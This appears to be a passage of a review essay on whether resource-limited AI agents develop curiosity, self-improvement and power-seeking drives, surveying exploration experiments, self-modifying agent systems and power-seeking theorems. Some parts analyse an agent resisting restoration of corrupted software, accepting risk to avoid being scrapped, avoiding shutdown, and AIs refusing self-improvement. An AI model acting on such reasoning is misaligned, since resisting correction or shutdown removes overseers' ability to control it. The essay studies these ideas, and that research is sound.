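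Two agents with the same limits can also behave differently. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks in conditions where exploring was only slightly better than not exploring. The networks differed only in their random starting connections, but some learned to explore and others never tried the risky machine. Lange and Sprekeler also warn that a strategy learned for one lifetime may not suit another. An agent that learned to explore on long tasks might keep exploring on short ones, where it loses reward by doing so, and an observer could easily mistake this habit for terminal curiosity.

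## Do language agents seek information of their own accord?

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions, such as writing text, running commands or calling other software. The small agents in the last section learned to explore through meta-reinforcement learning. A language model starts with what it learned from a vast amount of human writing, including textbooks on exploration and stories about curious people. It may therefore be skilled at exploring when a task calls for it. It may also look for information that no task calls for, which could be a sign of a curiosity drive, but a model that merely imitated curious people would do the same.

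### Pressing buttons

Early language models explored poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The model had 100 presses, and its prompt contained the results so far. Even after 20 presses of each button, a given worse button would have done at least as well as the best one about one time in eight, so an agent shouldn't abandon a button after a few bad results.

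In tests by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 often stopped exploring too early. With the plainest prompt and 500 button presses, it tried the best button only a handful of times in more than 60 per cent of runs and then never returned to it. Other combinations of model and prompt pressed every button about equally often without settling on one. The only combination that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average payout that a separate program had calculated. The same prompt failed without the table, so part of the problem was keeping track of the results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that in more complex settings nobody may know how to summarise the results for the model.

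Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested how Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters explore when given ten buttons and 50 presses. The smallest model tried four buttons on average and the larger two tried six or seven, and they tried hardly any new ones after the tenth press. The smallest also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record, even if it had given little reward. The largest mostly avoided this but kept returning to the best button it had found so far.

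The largest model could usually work out which button to press, but it often failed to press it. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out and then follow a standard exploration rule, which adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons the agent has tried less often. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. It then pressed that button in only 21 per cent of those cases, and in 58 per cent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the rule itself, so it could use information that it didn't seek unprompted.

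Reinforcement learning on the task reward raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried from 40 per cent to about half. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button it tried raised this to 70 per cent and also improved its choices overall. This is modest evidence for the drive claim in language models. It seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that agents gathered information better when trained on the final outcome than on immediate progress. But a bonus for untried buttons soon runs out, like Lidayan and colleagues' bonus for untried levers.

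### Giving up the first attempt

Meta-reinforcement learning also works on language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong and could read it during the next attempt. Training gave each attempt credit for success in later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. A comparison model trained on the same number of attempts, but each was independent of the others. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper, and shopping on a simulated website. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model had solved after one, two and three attempts.

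| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Linked attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Linked attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Shopping | Separate attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Shopping | Linked attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper, the model with linked attempts did 8 points worse than the comparison model on the first attempt but 19 points better by the third. If a success on the second attempt counts for 0.6 and one on the third for 0.36, as in training, it scores about 0.60 per task and the comparison model about 0.54. By this measure, its later gains outweighed its weaker first attempt, as one would expect if it used the first attempt partly to learn.

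The figures don't prove that the model deliberately looked for information. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so the improvement there came from learning from mistakes, not from uncovering hidden facts. Jiang and colleagues' more direct evidence is that the model's attempts at a given task varied more than the comparison model's. But the untrained model's attempts varied most, and it rarely succeeded.

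The model did better still when it kept only its notes and discarded the full record of earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, this raised its success rate after three attempts from 74.4 to 80.5 per cent. An agent that can attend to only a limited amount of text can do better with a short summary of what it has learned than with the full record.

### Finding without noticing

An agent can come across useful information and still ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three standard tests for language agents. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution file in about 80 per cent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails and calendars, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5 per cent of attempts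 the documentation for a command that would display the full solution, but used the command in only 0.5 per cent.

The agents might have been refusing to use the solutions on purpose, since opening a file of answers looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning after each time they saw a solution, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the prompt, the agents used it much more. Training against cheating could still produce a habit of ignoring such files without comment, so the test may measure willingness as well as attention. But longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solutions in Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 per cent, which is hard to explain if it had a firm habit of refusing.

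Two other results are consistent with agents following routines. Giving agents a tool for editing files improved their ordinary performance but made them less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing. A model trained narrowly on AppWorld succeeded on a single attempt 44.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for a model trained on a broader set of tasks. Over ten attempts, however, the broadly trained model solved more, 69.0 per cent against 65.8. The narrow training had taught a routine that worked more often on a single attempt but left the model with fewer alternatives when it failed.

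Instructions to explore improved performance on the original tests by 2.6 points on average. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also found that guidance led agents to explore more strategically and to repeat observations or change several variables at once less often. Without guidance, the amount of strategic exploration varied between models, and more of it did not necessarily mean better performance. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of training meant to make agents act on unexpected findings, and none worked.

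These results are evidence that the behaviour claim does not hold for every agent. The information was free, relevant and already on the screen, so an agent that maximised expected utility would have used it unless it valued not using it. However, the three models Engländer and colleagues tested were weaker than the best models of 2026.

### Choosing experiments

Stronger models are much better at investigating when the task depends on it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each run had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least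 two for each problem, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

Efficiency here means how little computing time a model needs to match an expert's score, so a model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differ greatly between problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the best expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

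Computing time is scarce in these problems, so an agent will reach a given score sooner if it skips experiments whose results it can already predict. An agent will also reach it sooner if its first ideas are better because it has read more of the literature, and the efficiency score alone can't distinguish the two.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. They compared the models' errors with the error from guessing that the score would be the same as last time, and with the minimum error that random variation makes unavoidable. The best models closed about half the gap between the two. These models can therefore recognise some experiments that are not worth running.

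In another test, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, had to write at least 200,000 tokens of thought between experiments unless the current one finished first. It often wrote numerical predictions before seeing a result, and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. The total cost rose by 53 per cent. Thinking may therefore replace some experiments.

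The clearest case of unprompted information-seeking came when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems. In almost every run, Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5 built their own tests to measure their performance. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen as a likely match for the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often gave misleading results. Both models' efficiency fell by about half or more, but with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant.

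The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the human submissions did either.

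TasteVal is strong evidence that a capable language agent can choose experiments well when they help it reach a goal. Every experiment was a means to a higher score, so the results aren't evidence of a curiosity drive.

### Curiosity by design

Some designers have given language models an intrinsic reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, discusses several such systems. One of them, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, trains models to reason and gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability. A model that always solves geometry problems with coordinates might therefore earn a bonus for using symmetry instead.

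Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus rewards variety in the model's own output rather than learning about how the world responds. The objection is sound for an agent that acts in an environment, but it is weaker in mathematics, where the model can learn only by thinking. There, trying an unusual line of reasoning may be a way to explore.

Other systems apply the reward to the environment. WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to actions, explores where those hypotheses predict badly, and then revises them. Rewarding learning progress worked less well in WorldLLM because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery prompts a model for its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an analysis of real data, and directs its search towards hypotheses that produce large changes in belief, which is close to rewarding information gain.

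Because language models learn from examples in the prompt without any change to the network, a designer could quickly estimate an agent's learning progress by comparing the model's predictions with and without a new observation in the prompt, and reward the agent for the improvement. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that this method can't give an unbiased measure of learning progress in general when actions can change the state of the world. In a class of simpler problems that includes choosing which examples to label and which experiments to run, the reward approaches the true learning progress as the amount of data grows.

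Amayuelas and colleagues argue that language agents without additions like these don't explore curiously. While such an agent works, its network stays the same, and its behaviour varies only because the prompt grows and the program picks words partly at random. They would call a system curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions by where it expects to improve, and keeps what it has learned after the observations have left the prompt. To be curious in a fully open-ended way, it must also choose its own questions.

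A language model's predictions do improve as results accumulate in its prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but not the others. Requiring lasting memory seems too strict a test for a drive, because Sorg and colleagues' forgetful bird had a curiosity drive in the ordinary engineering sense, although it learned almost nothing that lasted. The condition about choosing actions matters more, because it distinguishes an agent that acts in order to learn from one that learns while doing something else.

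### Agents with nothing to do

If language agents have a curiosity drive that nobody designed, it should be easiest to see when they have no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could act only by storing notes between cycles and sending messages to a human operator. Szeider told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

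The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 reviewed from memory how ants find food, designed a new search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warnings, and wrote a program to test it, but had no way to run the program. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and was wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature. Every GPT-5 and o3 run was a project, and every Claude Opus 4.1 run was philosophical.

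The prompt called for much of the behaviour that looks like curiosity here. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what an agent would investigate if free to follow its interests. A useful control would run the same models with a prompt that described them as designed for rest, or for keeping tidy records. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation is that the models learned the behaviour from human writing.

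The agents also sought little new information. Asking the operator was their only way to learn anything they didn't already have stored, and o3 did so less than once per run on average. Claude Sonnet 4 sent about eight messages per run, the most of any model. No agent in any run asked for more capabilities, although one that valued knowledge for its own sake would have had an obvious reason to ask for internet access. This is evidence against terminal curiosity in these models, but it is weak because ten cycles is a short time and the agents may have assumed their tools were fixed.

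A model's questions to its users are ambiguous in the same way. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) classifies the questions that models ask in conversation and finds that reflective and exploratory ones can encourage people to stay curious. It measures curiosity only as expressed in conversation. A model could ask such questions without using the answers, either because people ask them in the text it learned from or because its developer trained it to sound inquisitive.

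A model that talks like a curious person also doesn't necessarily learn like one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models and people chose goals differently when they directed their own learning.

### Skill, imitation or drive?

A better test would measure what agents choose instead of what they write. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering an agent several actions of similar value for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. Suppose two buttons give the same reward, and one also displays part of a pattern that the agent could learn but will never need. An agent that seeks information only as a means should have no preference between them. The experimenter can then gradually lower the informative button's reward to see how much the agent will give up to see the pattern.

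*Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that a language model's associations with the words in a bandit problem bias how it explores. A model may press a button called "mystery" because of the name alone, so the experimenter should swap the names and repeat the test with dull ones. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the test | Skill at serving the task | Imitation of curious talk | Curiosity drive |
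|---|---|---|---|
| The information becomes useless | Stops looking | Follows the prompt's tone | Keeps looking |
| The wording becomes dull | Looks if it is useful | Stops looking | Keeps looking |
| Looking reduces the reward slightly | Looks if it is worth it | May express interest but not pay | Often pays |

Passing all three tests would not show where the behaviour came from. It could be a habit left over from training, as Lange and Sprekeler warned. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore add a step: disable the internal signal that supposedly produces the preference and check that the preference disappears. This is simple when a designer added the signal, but in an ordinary language model researchers would first have to find it among billions of parameters.

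A model can also acquire a drive through imitation. If it has learned from human writing to favour informative actions in unfamiliar situations, even when the information is useless and seeking it reduces the model's reward, it has a curiosity drive. Imitation counts against a drive only if the model writes as if it were curious but doesn't act that way. Szeider's experiment could hardly test this, because its agents could do almost nothing except write.

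## Do limits also push agents to improve themselves?

An agent that keeps making poor decisions can gather more facts, think longer each time, or change the way it thinks. As Omohundro and Bostrom argue, almost any goal gives it a reason to change the way it thinks, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. The argument applies only to agents with limits, because an agent that already found the best action instantly would gain nothing from better reasoning.

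A better method improves every later decision, whereas a single computation improves only one. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro says that a system with more efficient algorithms will perform better "forever". He adds that a subtle change to its goals would last just as long. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail and to write down their goals explicitly before changing anything.

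### What a better method is worth

Suppose the parcel robot earns 0.60 per delivery, and a new route planner would raise this to 0.66. Installing the planner takes as long as 20 deliveries, so the robot gives up 12. Suppose also that the installation has a probability r of corrupting the robot's goal, so that nothing it does afterwards has any value by its present standards. If n deliveries remain, the change is worth

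n × [(1 − r) × 0.66 − 0.60] − 12

| Risk of a corrupted goal | Average gain per delivery | Deliveries needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 200 |
| 5% | 0.027 | about 444 |
| 9% | 0.0006 | 20,000 |
| 10% | −0.006 | never |

A long future makes up for the time an agent spends installing an improvement, but not for the risk that the change corrupts its goal, because the damage from a corrupted goal would last as long as the benefit from a better planner.

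Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far an agent should go in repairing its own reasoning. Someone with inconsistent beliefs may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would try to remove every weakness of this kind, including those nobody is exploiting yet, unless doing so took too many resources. Bostrom replies that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of checking. For a bounded agent, fixing most of these weaknesses would probably take too many resources, so Bostrom's account seems more realistic.

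### Proof before change

An agent could avoid the risk by changing itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that follows this rule. One part of it works on the task, perhaps badly, while another part searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the utility function and whatever is known about the environment. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

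E[utility if the machine switches now] > E[utility if it keeps its present code]

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. If it keeps its present code, it also keeps searching, so the value of keeping that code includes the value of any better change it might find later. The machine therefore won't switch for a small gain if it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber proves that any switch it makes is the best available, given its axioms and its original method of search.

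The machine often doesn't need to calculate either utility to prove that a change is worthwhile. For example, the proof may be easy if doubling the speed of a subroutine takes a moment and the machine will run for years. The machine can also explore without a curiosity drive, because it can run experiments if it can prove that the results should increase its reward. It can change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one.

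Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a life of 100 years might spend 10 years building faster hardware. If it earned no reward in those years, it would have to be at least 1.11 times as productive in the other 90 to make up for it. A machine with only 20 years left that also spent 10 years this way would have to double its productivity. The rule can also make a machine less intelligent. If its best option is to press one lever forever, as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher, much as the sea squirt digests part of its brain.

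Requiring proof that a change will help is too strict for most useful changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some improvements. A bounded machine also misses those it could prove only with more time or memory. Slow reasoners therefore have the most to gain from a better method, but they are also the least able to prove that it is better. Many practical improvements also depend on facts that nobody knows how to write as axioms. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that an extra testing tool may help or confuse a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained.

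### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and colleagues built a system that tests its changes instead. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is most likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants. The preference for few descendants works rather like a bonus for visiting rarely visited places.

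The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the first agent and by the best agent the system found. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Test | Agent developed on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0 | 33.0 |
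| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The second and third rows show that the improvements also worked with models the system didn't have while it was developing the agent. The improvements included viewing a file by line number instead of all at once, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a problem.

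In a version where the first agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that agents better at programming were also better at improving themselves. A version without the archive, in which each change built on the latest agent, made very little progress on SWE-bench. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

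Later systems let agents change more. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, and extends the method beyond programming. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes an agent's whole line of descendants into account, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

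Zhang and colleagues' results show that agents can improve themselves, but not that they are inclined to. The designers wrote a loop that prompts each selected agent for its next feature, and the agents can't change the archive or the rule for selecting from it. An agent that would never touch its own code unless told to would produce the same results. To test inclination, researchers could give an agent a queue of unrelated tasks and let it edit its own tools without telling it that it can. If the agent improves itself as a means to an end, it should do so more often when the queue is longer. Szeider's idle agents never asked for more capabilities, but they had no task that more capabilities would have helped with.

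### Relaxing the tightest limit

Agents also have limited senses, memory and power to act. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that an agent driven by curiosity should relax whichever limit does most to slow its learning, as long as the gain justifies the resources. At each step, the agent's reward is

learning progress − λ_O C_O − λ_E C_E − λ_C C_C − λ_M C_M

where the four Cs measure how much the agent uses for observing, acting, computing and remembering, and each λ sets how heavily that use counts. Some of the agent's actions can change its limits.

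Suppose the parcel robot learns 100 bits a day. A better camera would raise this to 130, a faster processor to 110 and more memory to 180. If the three upgrades use the same resources, the robot should choose the memory. The camera might then become the tightest limit. Csaky predicts that an agent will keep upgrading in this way until it is no longer worthwhile. An agent that never upgraded despite clear gains, or that always upgraded regardless of what it gave up, would count against the prediction.

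The prediction is about agents that already have a curiosity drive. The same reasoning works with task reward in place of learning progress, but the best upgrade may be different. For example, a robot that delivers late because its motor is weak should improve the motor, even if more memory would help it learn faster.

Csaky also conjectures that limits might push agents towards better prediction even when nothing rewards learning. Acting, remembering and revising plans all use resources, and an agent that predicts well wastes fewer of them. The conjecture would fail if tighter limits simply made an agent's behaviour collapse. Something like this happened to Lange and Sprekeler's networks, which stopped exploring when their lives were too short, but those networks didn't lose reward for using memory or computation. Csaky proposes to begin with a grid world in which an agent divides a budget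 between observing, acting and thinking. The programme has no experimental results yet.

### Why an agent might refuse

Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that people's usual reasons for fearing a more capable AI apply equally to an AI that is considering building one. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and trains a better successor. If each is rewarded only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Even an exact copy can compete with the original if its goal refers to its own output.

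Sharing the same reward doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can learn a goal that differs from what its reward measures. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because that was how it earned its reward. The successor may discover that casting paperclips is faster, and learn to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it is a failure. Salib cites an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. An AI also can't simply copy its learned goals into a successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret.

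An AI that modified itself would face the same risk. On the AI Alignment Forum, Salib adds that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change them back.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty that arises even for an agent that knows exactly what its goals are. An agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Suppose both agents act only on what they can prove from the same axioms. The first must then prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove this about itself. The first agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around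 the obstacle, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to trust its successor.

Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving themselves, and passing their goals on reliably. He thinks they will probably appear in that order, from easiest to hardest. AIs of roughly human ability would then refuse to improve themselves until they could pass their goals on reliably, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if the AIs have any say".

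The first two abilities seem to be arriving in that order. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could already explain the danger but was not yet much good at AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn have since found that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments in AI research more efficiently than human experts. Progress has not levelled off. This doesn't refute Salib, because people still decide what these models work on, but it does show that a model can understand the argument and still do the research when asked.

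### Improvements an agent can trust

Salib's objection is strongest when an agent retrains the part of itself that holds its goals. Adding a calculator, a search engine or a better text editor doesn't change that part. The language model stayed fixed in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, so all the gains came from changes of this kind. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these changes roughly tripled the score. Omohundro had expected something similar, and suggests in his talk that an agent unable to change its own code might build another agent to do its computing.

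Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement. But an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. A mind running at a very different speed might also develop new priorities, though this concern applies more to large increases in speed than to small ones.

An agent can also make changes that someone else can undo. In the route planner example, a 10 per cent risk of a corrupted goal made the change a bad choice however many deliveries were left. Now suppose that the owner would notice the problem after 50 worthless deliveries and restore the old software, which again takes as long as 20 deliveries. The robot can then lose at most 42 through corruption, or 4.2 on average. Installation adds 12, for a total of 16.2. The average gain is 0.054 per delivery, so the change is worthwhile if more than 300 deliveries remain. The owner or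 an unmodified copy has to decide whether to restore the old software, because a robot with a corrupted goal might resist.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent's goals worse with each generation while its scores rise. They ran their agents in isolation, with time limits and a record of every change. An agent that cared about its own goals would have reason to take similar precautions with a modified copy of itself.

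Refusing to change can be risky too. If the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will scrap it and abandon deliveries, it can expect an average of only 0.48 per delivery by staying as it is. If installing the new planner would remove that danger, the robot can expect 0.594, even with a 10 per cent risk of corruption. It should then accept a risk that it would otherwise refuse, provided it has enough deliveries left to make up for the installation.

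A larger improvement also justifies a larger risk. If a change multiplies what an agent achieves by k, and a corrupted goal makes its later work worthless, a long-lived agent can accept any risk of corruption below 1 − 1/k. For the route planner, k is 1.1 and the limit is about 9 per cent. The limit would be 50 per cent for a twofold gain and 90 per cent for a tenfold gain. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which an agent with nearly unlimited goals has the chance to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it prefers. Such an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly and might accept a large risk to get it.

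The acceptable risk is lower if a corrupted agent would work against its old goal, as in Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. If the corrupted agent would do as much harm as the improved one would do good, the acceptable risk halves, to 25 per cent for a doubling and 45 per cent for a tenfold gain. No improvement, however large, would then justify a risk of 50 per cent.

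## Is seeking information a way of seeking power?

New facts, better reasoning and faster hardware all help an agent get what it wants, so in a loose sense they are all forms of power. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capable agents to seek power whatever their terminal goals. Tarsney states this claim precisely enough to prove parts of it, and treats seeking information as one case of seeking power.

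### A wider choice of lotteries

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree. Some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

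Because nobody knows what future agents will want, Tarsney gives the agent a random utility function. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, must give every kind of preference some chance, and must not make the agent indifferent to everything. The agent then maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. A goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as the alternative, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to.

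Take the robot that can leave a parcel at reception or carry it up to a woman who is in her office with probability 0.4. Without ringing first, it can leave the parcel at reception, go up with a 40 per cent chance of a handover and a 60 per cent chance of a wasted trip, or choose between the two at random. If it can ring for free, it keeps all these lotteries, because it can ignore the answer, and it gains new ones. By going up only if she answers, it hands over the parcel with probability 0.4 and leaves it at reception with probability 0.6. It could also go up only if she doesn't answer, which would suit a robot that valued wasted trips.

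Free information never removes any of the lotteries available to an agent, and it often adds some. This is another form of Good's theorem. An option is strictly convergent when its set of lotteries contains all of the other option's lotteries and more (Tarsney's Proposition 1). Some utility functions rank an added lottery best, and none makes the agent worse off for having it.

Agents can be more likely to ring than not even when most have no reason to. The call changes what the robot does only if the robot ranks reception between the other two outcomes. If no two outcomes tie, that happens for one random agent in three. The other two thirds are indifferent and half of them ring anyway, so two in three ring in total. But if ringing uses up even a little of anything they value, at most a third will ring. Information is useful to more agents when they have more options. Suppose it reveals which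 of two states the world is in, and each of ten actions has a different outcome in each state. The same action is then best in both states for only one random agent in ten, so the other nine have a reason to look.

Now suppose the robot is in a lift with three unmarked buttons, each equally likely to lead to any of three floors. Whichever button it presses, it has a one in three chance of reaching each floor, but if it reads the wiring diagram on the wall, it can reach any floor for certain. The diagram expands its options in every direction, and by Proposition 2 this kind of power is absolutely convergent. Every agent that prefers one floor to another will read the diagram, even at some small loss or risk. Learning what one's own actions do is therefore closer to all-purpose power than learning whether a particular person is in.

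### Options that cannot be ranked

Most real choices differ from the lift example because studying one thing takes time the agent could have spent on another. Each option therefore rules out some lotteries that the other leaves open.

Tarsney tries to compare such options by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. A plan of the east wing and a plan of the west wing might then count as equally powerful, although they help the robot reach different rooms. Proposition 3 is that power in this sense is only weakly convergent. Suppose one lift takes the robot to floors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second lift has two settings, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second lift offers more choice, and relabelling the floors makes its first setting match the first lift. But a robot that prefers floor 1 to floor 2 takes the first lift and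 a robot with the opposite preference takes the second, so random agents split evenly between the lifts.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which guarantees a satisfactory result instead of giving it one 11 times in 12. An agent that cares about a single prize prefers the second, which raises its chance of getting the prize from one in nine to one in four. The first agent would look for information about how to avoid the disaster and the second for information about how to get the prize, so predicting what an agent will look for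 requires knowing something about its goals.

The ranking problem matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser likes absolute power at least as much as any other position, and likes nearly absolute power almost as much. An agent close to it would have a strong reason to learn whatever it still didn't know. But Tarsney thinks the convergence result may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where even the most powerful get only part of what they want.

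### The power-seeking theorems

Earlier proofs concern reinforcement learning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average reward that an agent starting there could get, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, permanent shutdown has a POWER of one half. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of two thirds, because the agent can choose the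 larger of two rewards.

The main argument works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one door leads to a room with two places to stay and another to a room with three. If a reward function makes the smaller room the better choice, swapping the rewards of its two places with those of two places in the larger room makes the larger room better. So at least half of the possible arrangements of rewards favour the larger room or leave the two tied. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so a patient agent will avoid it under most arrangements. In a small example with shutdown and three other places to stay, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the minimum share from half to three quarters. The paper also extends the result to many agents that are not optimal, as long as changing their target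 can redirect their choices.

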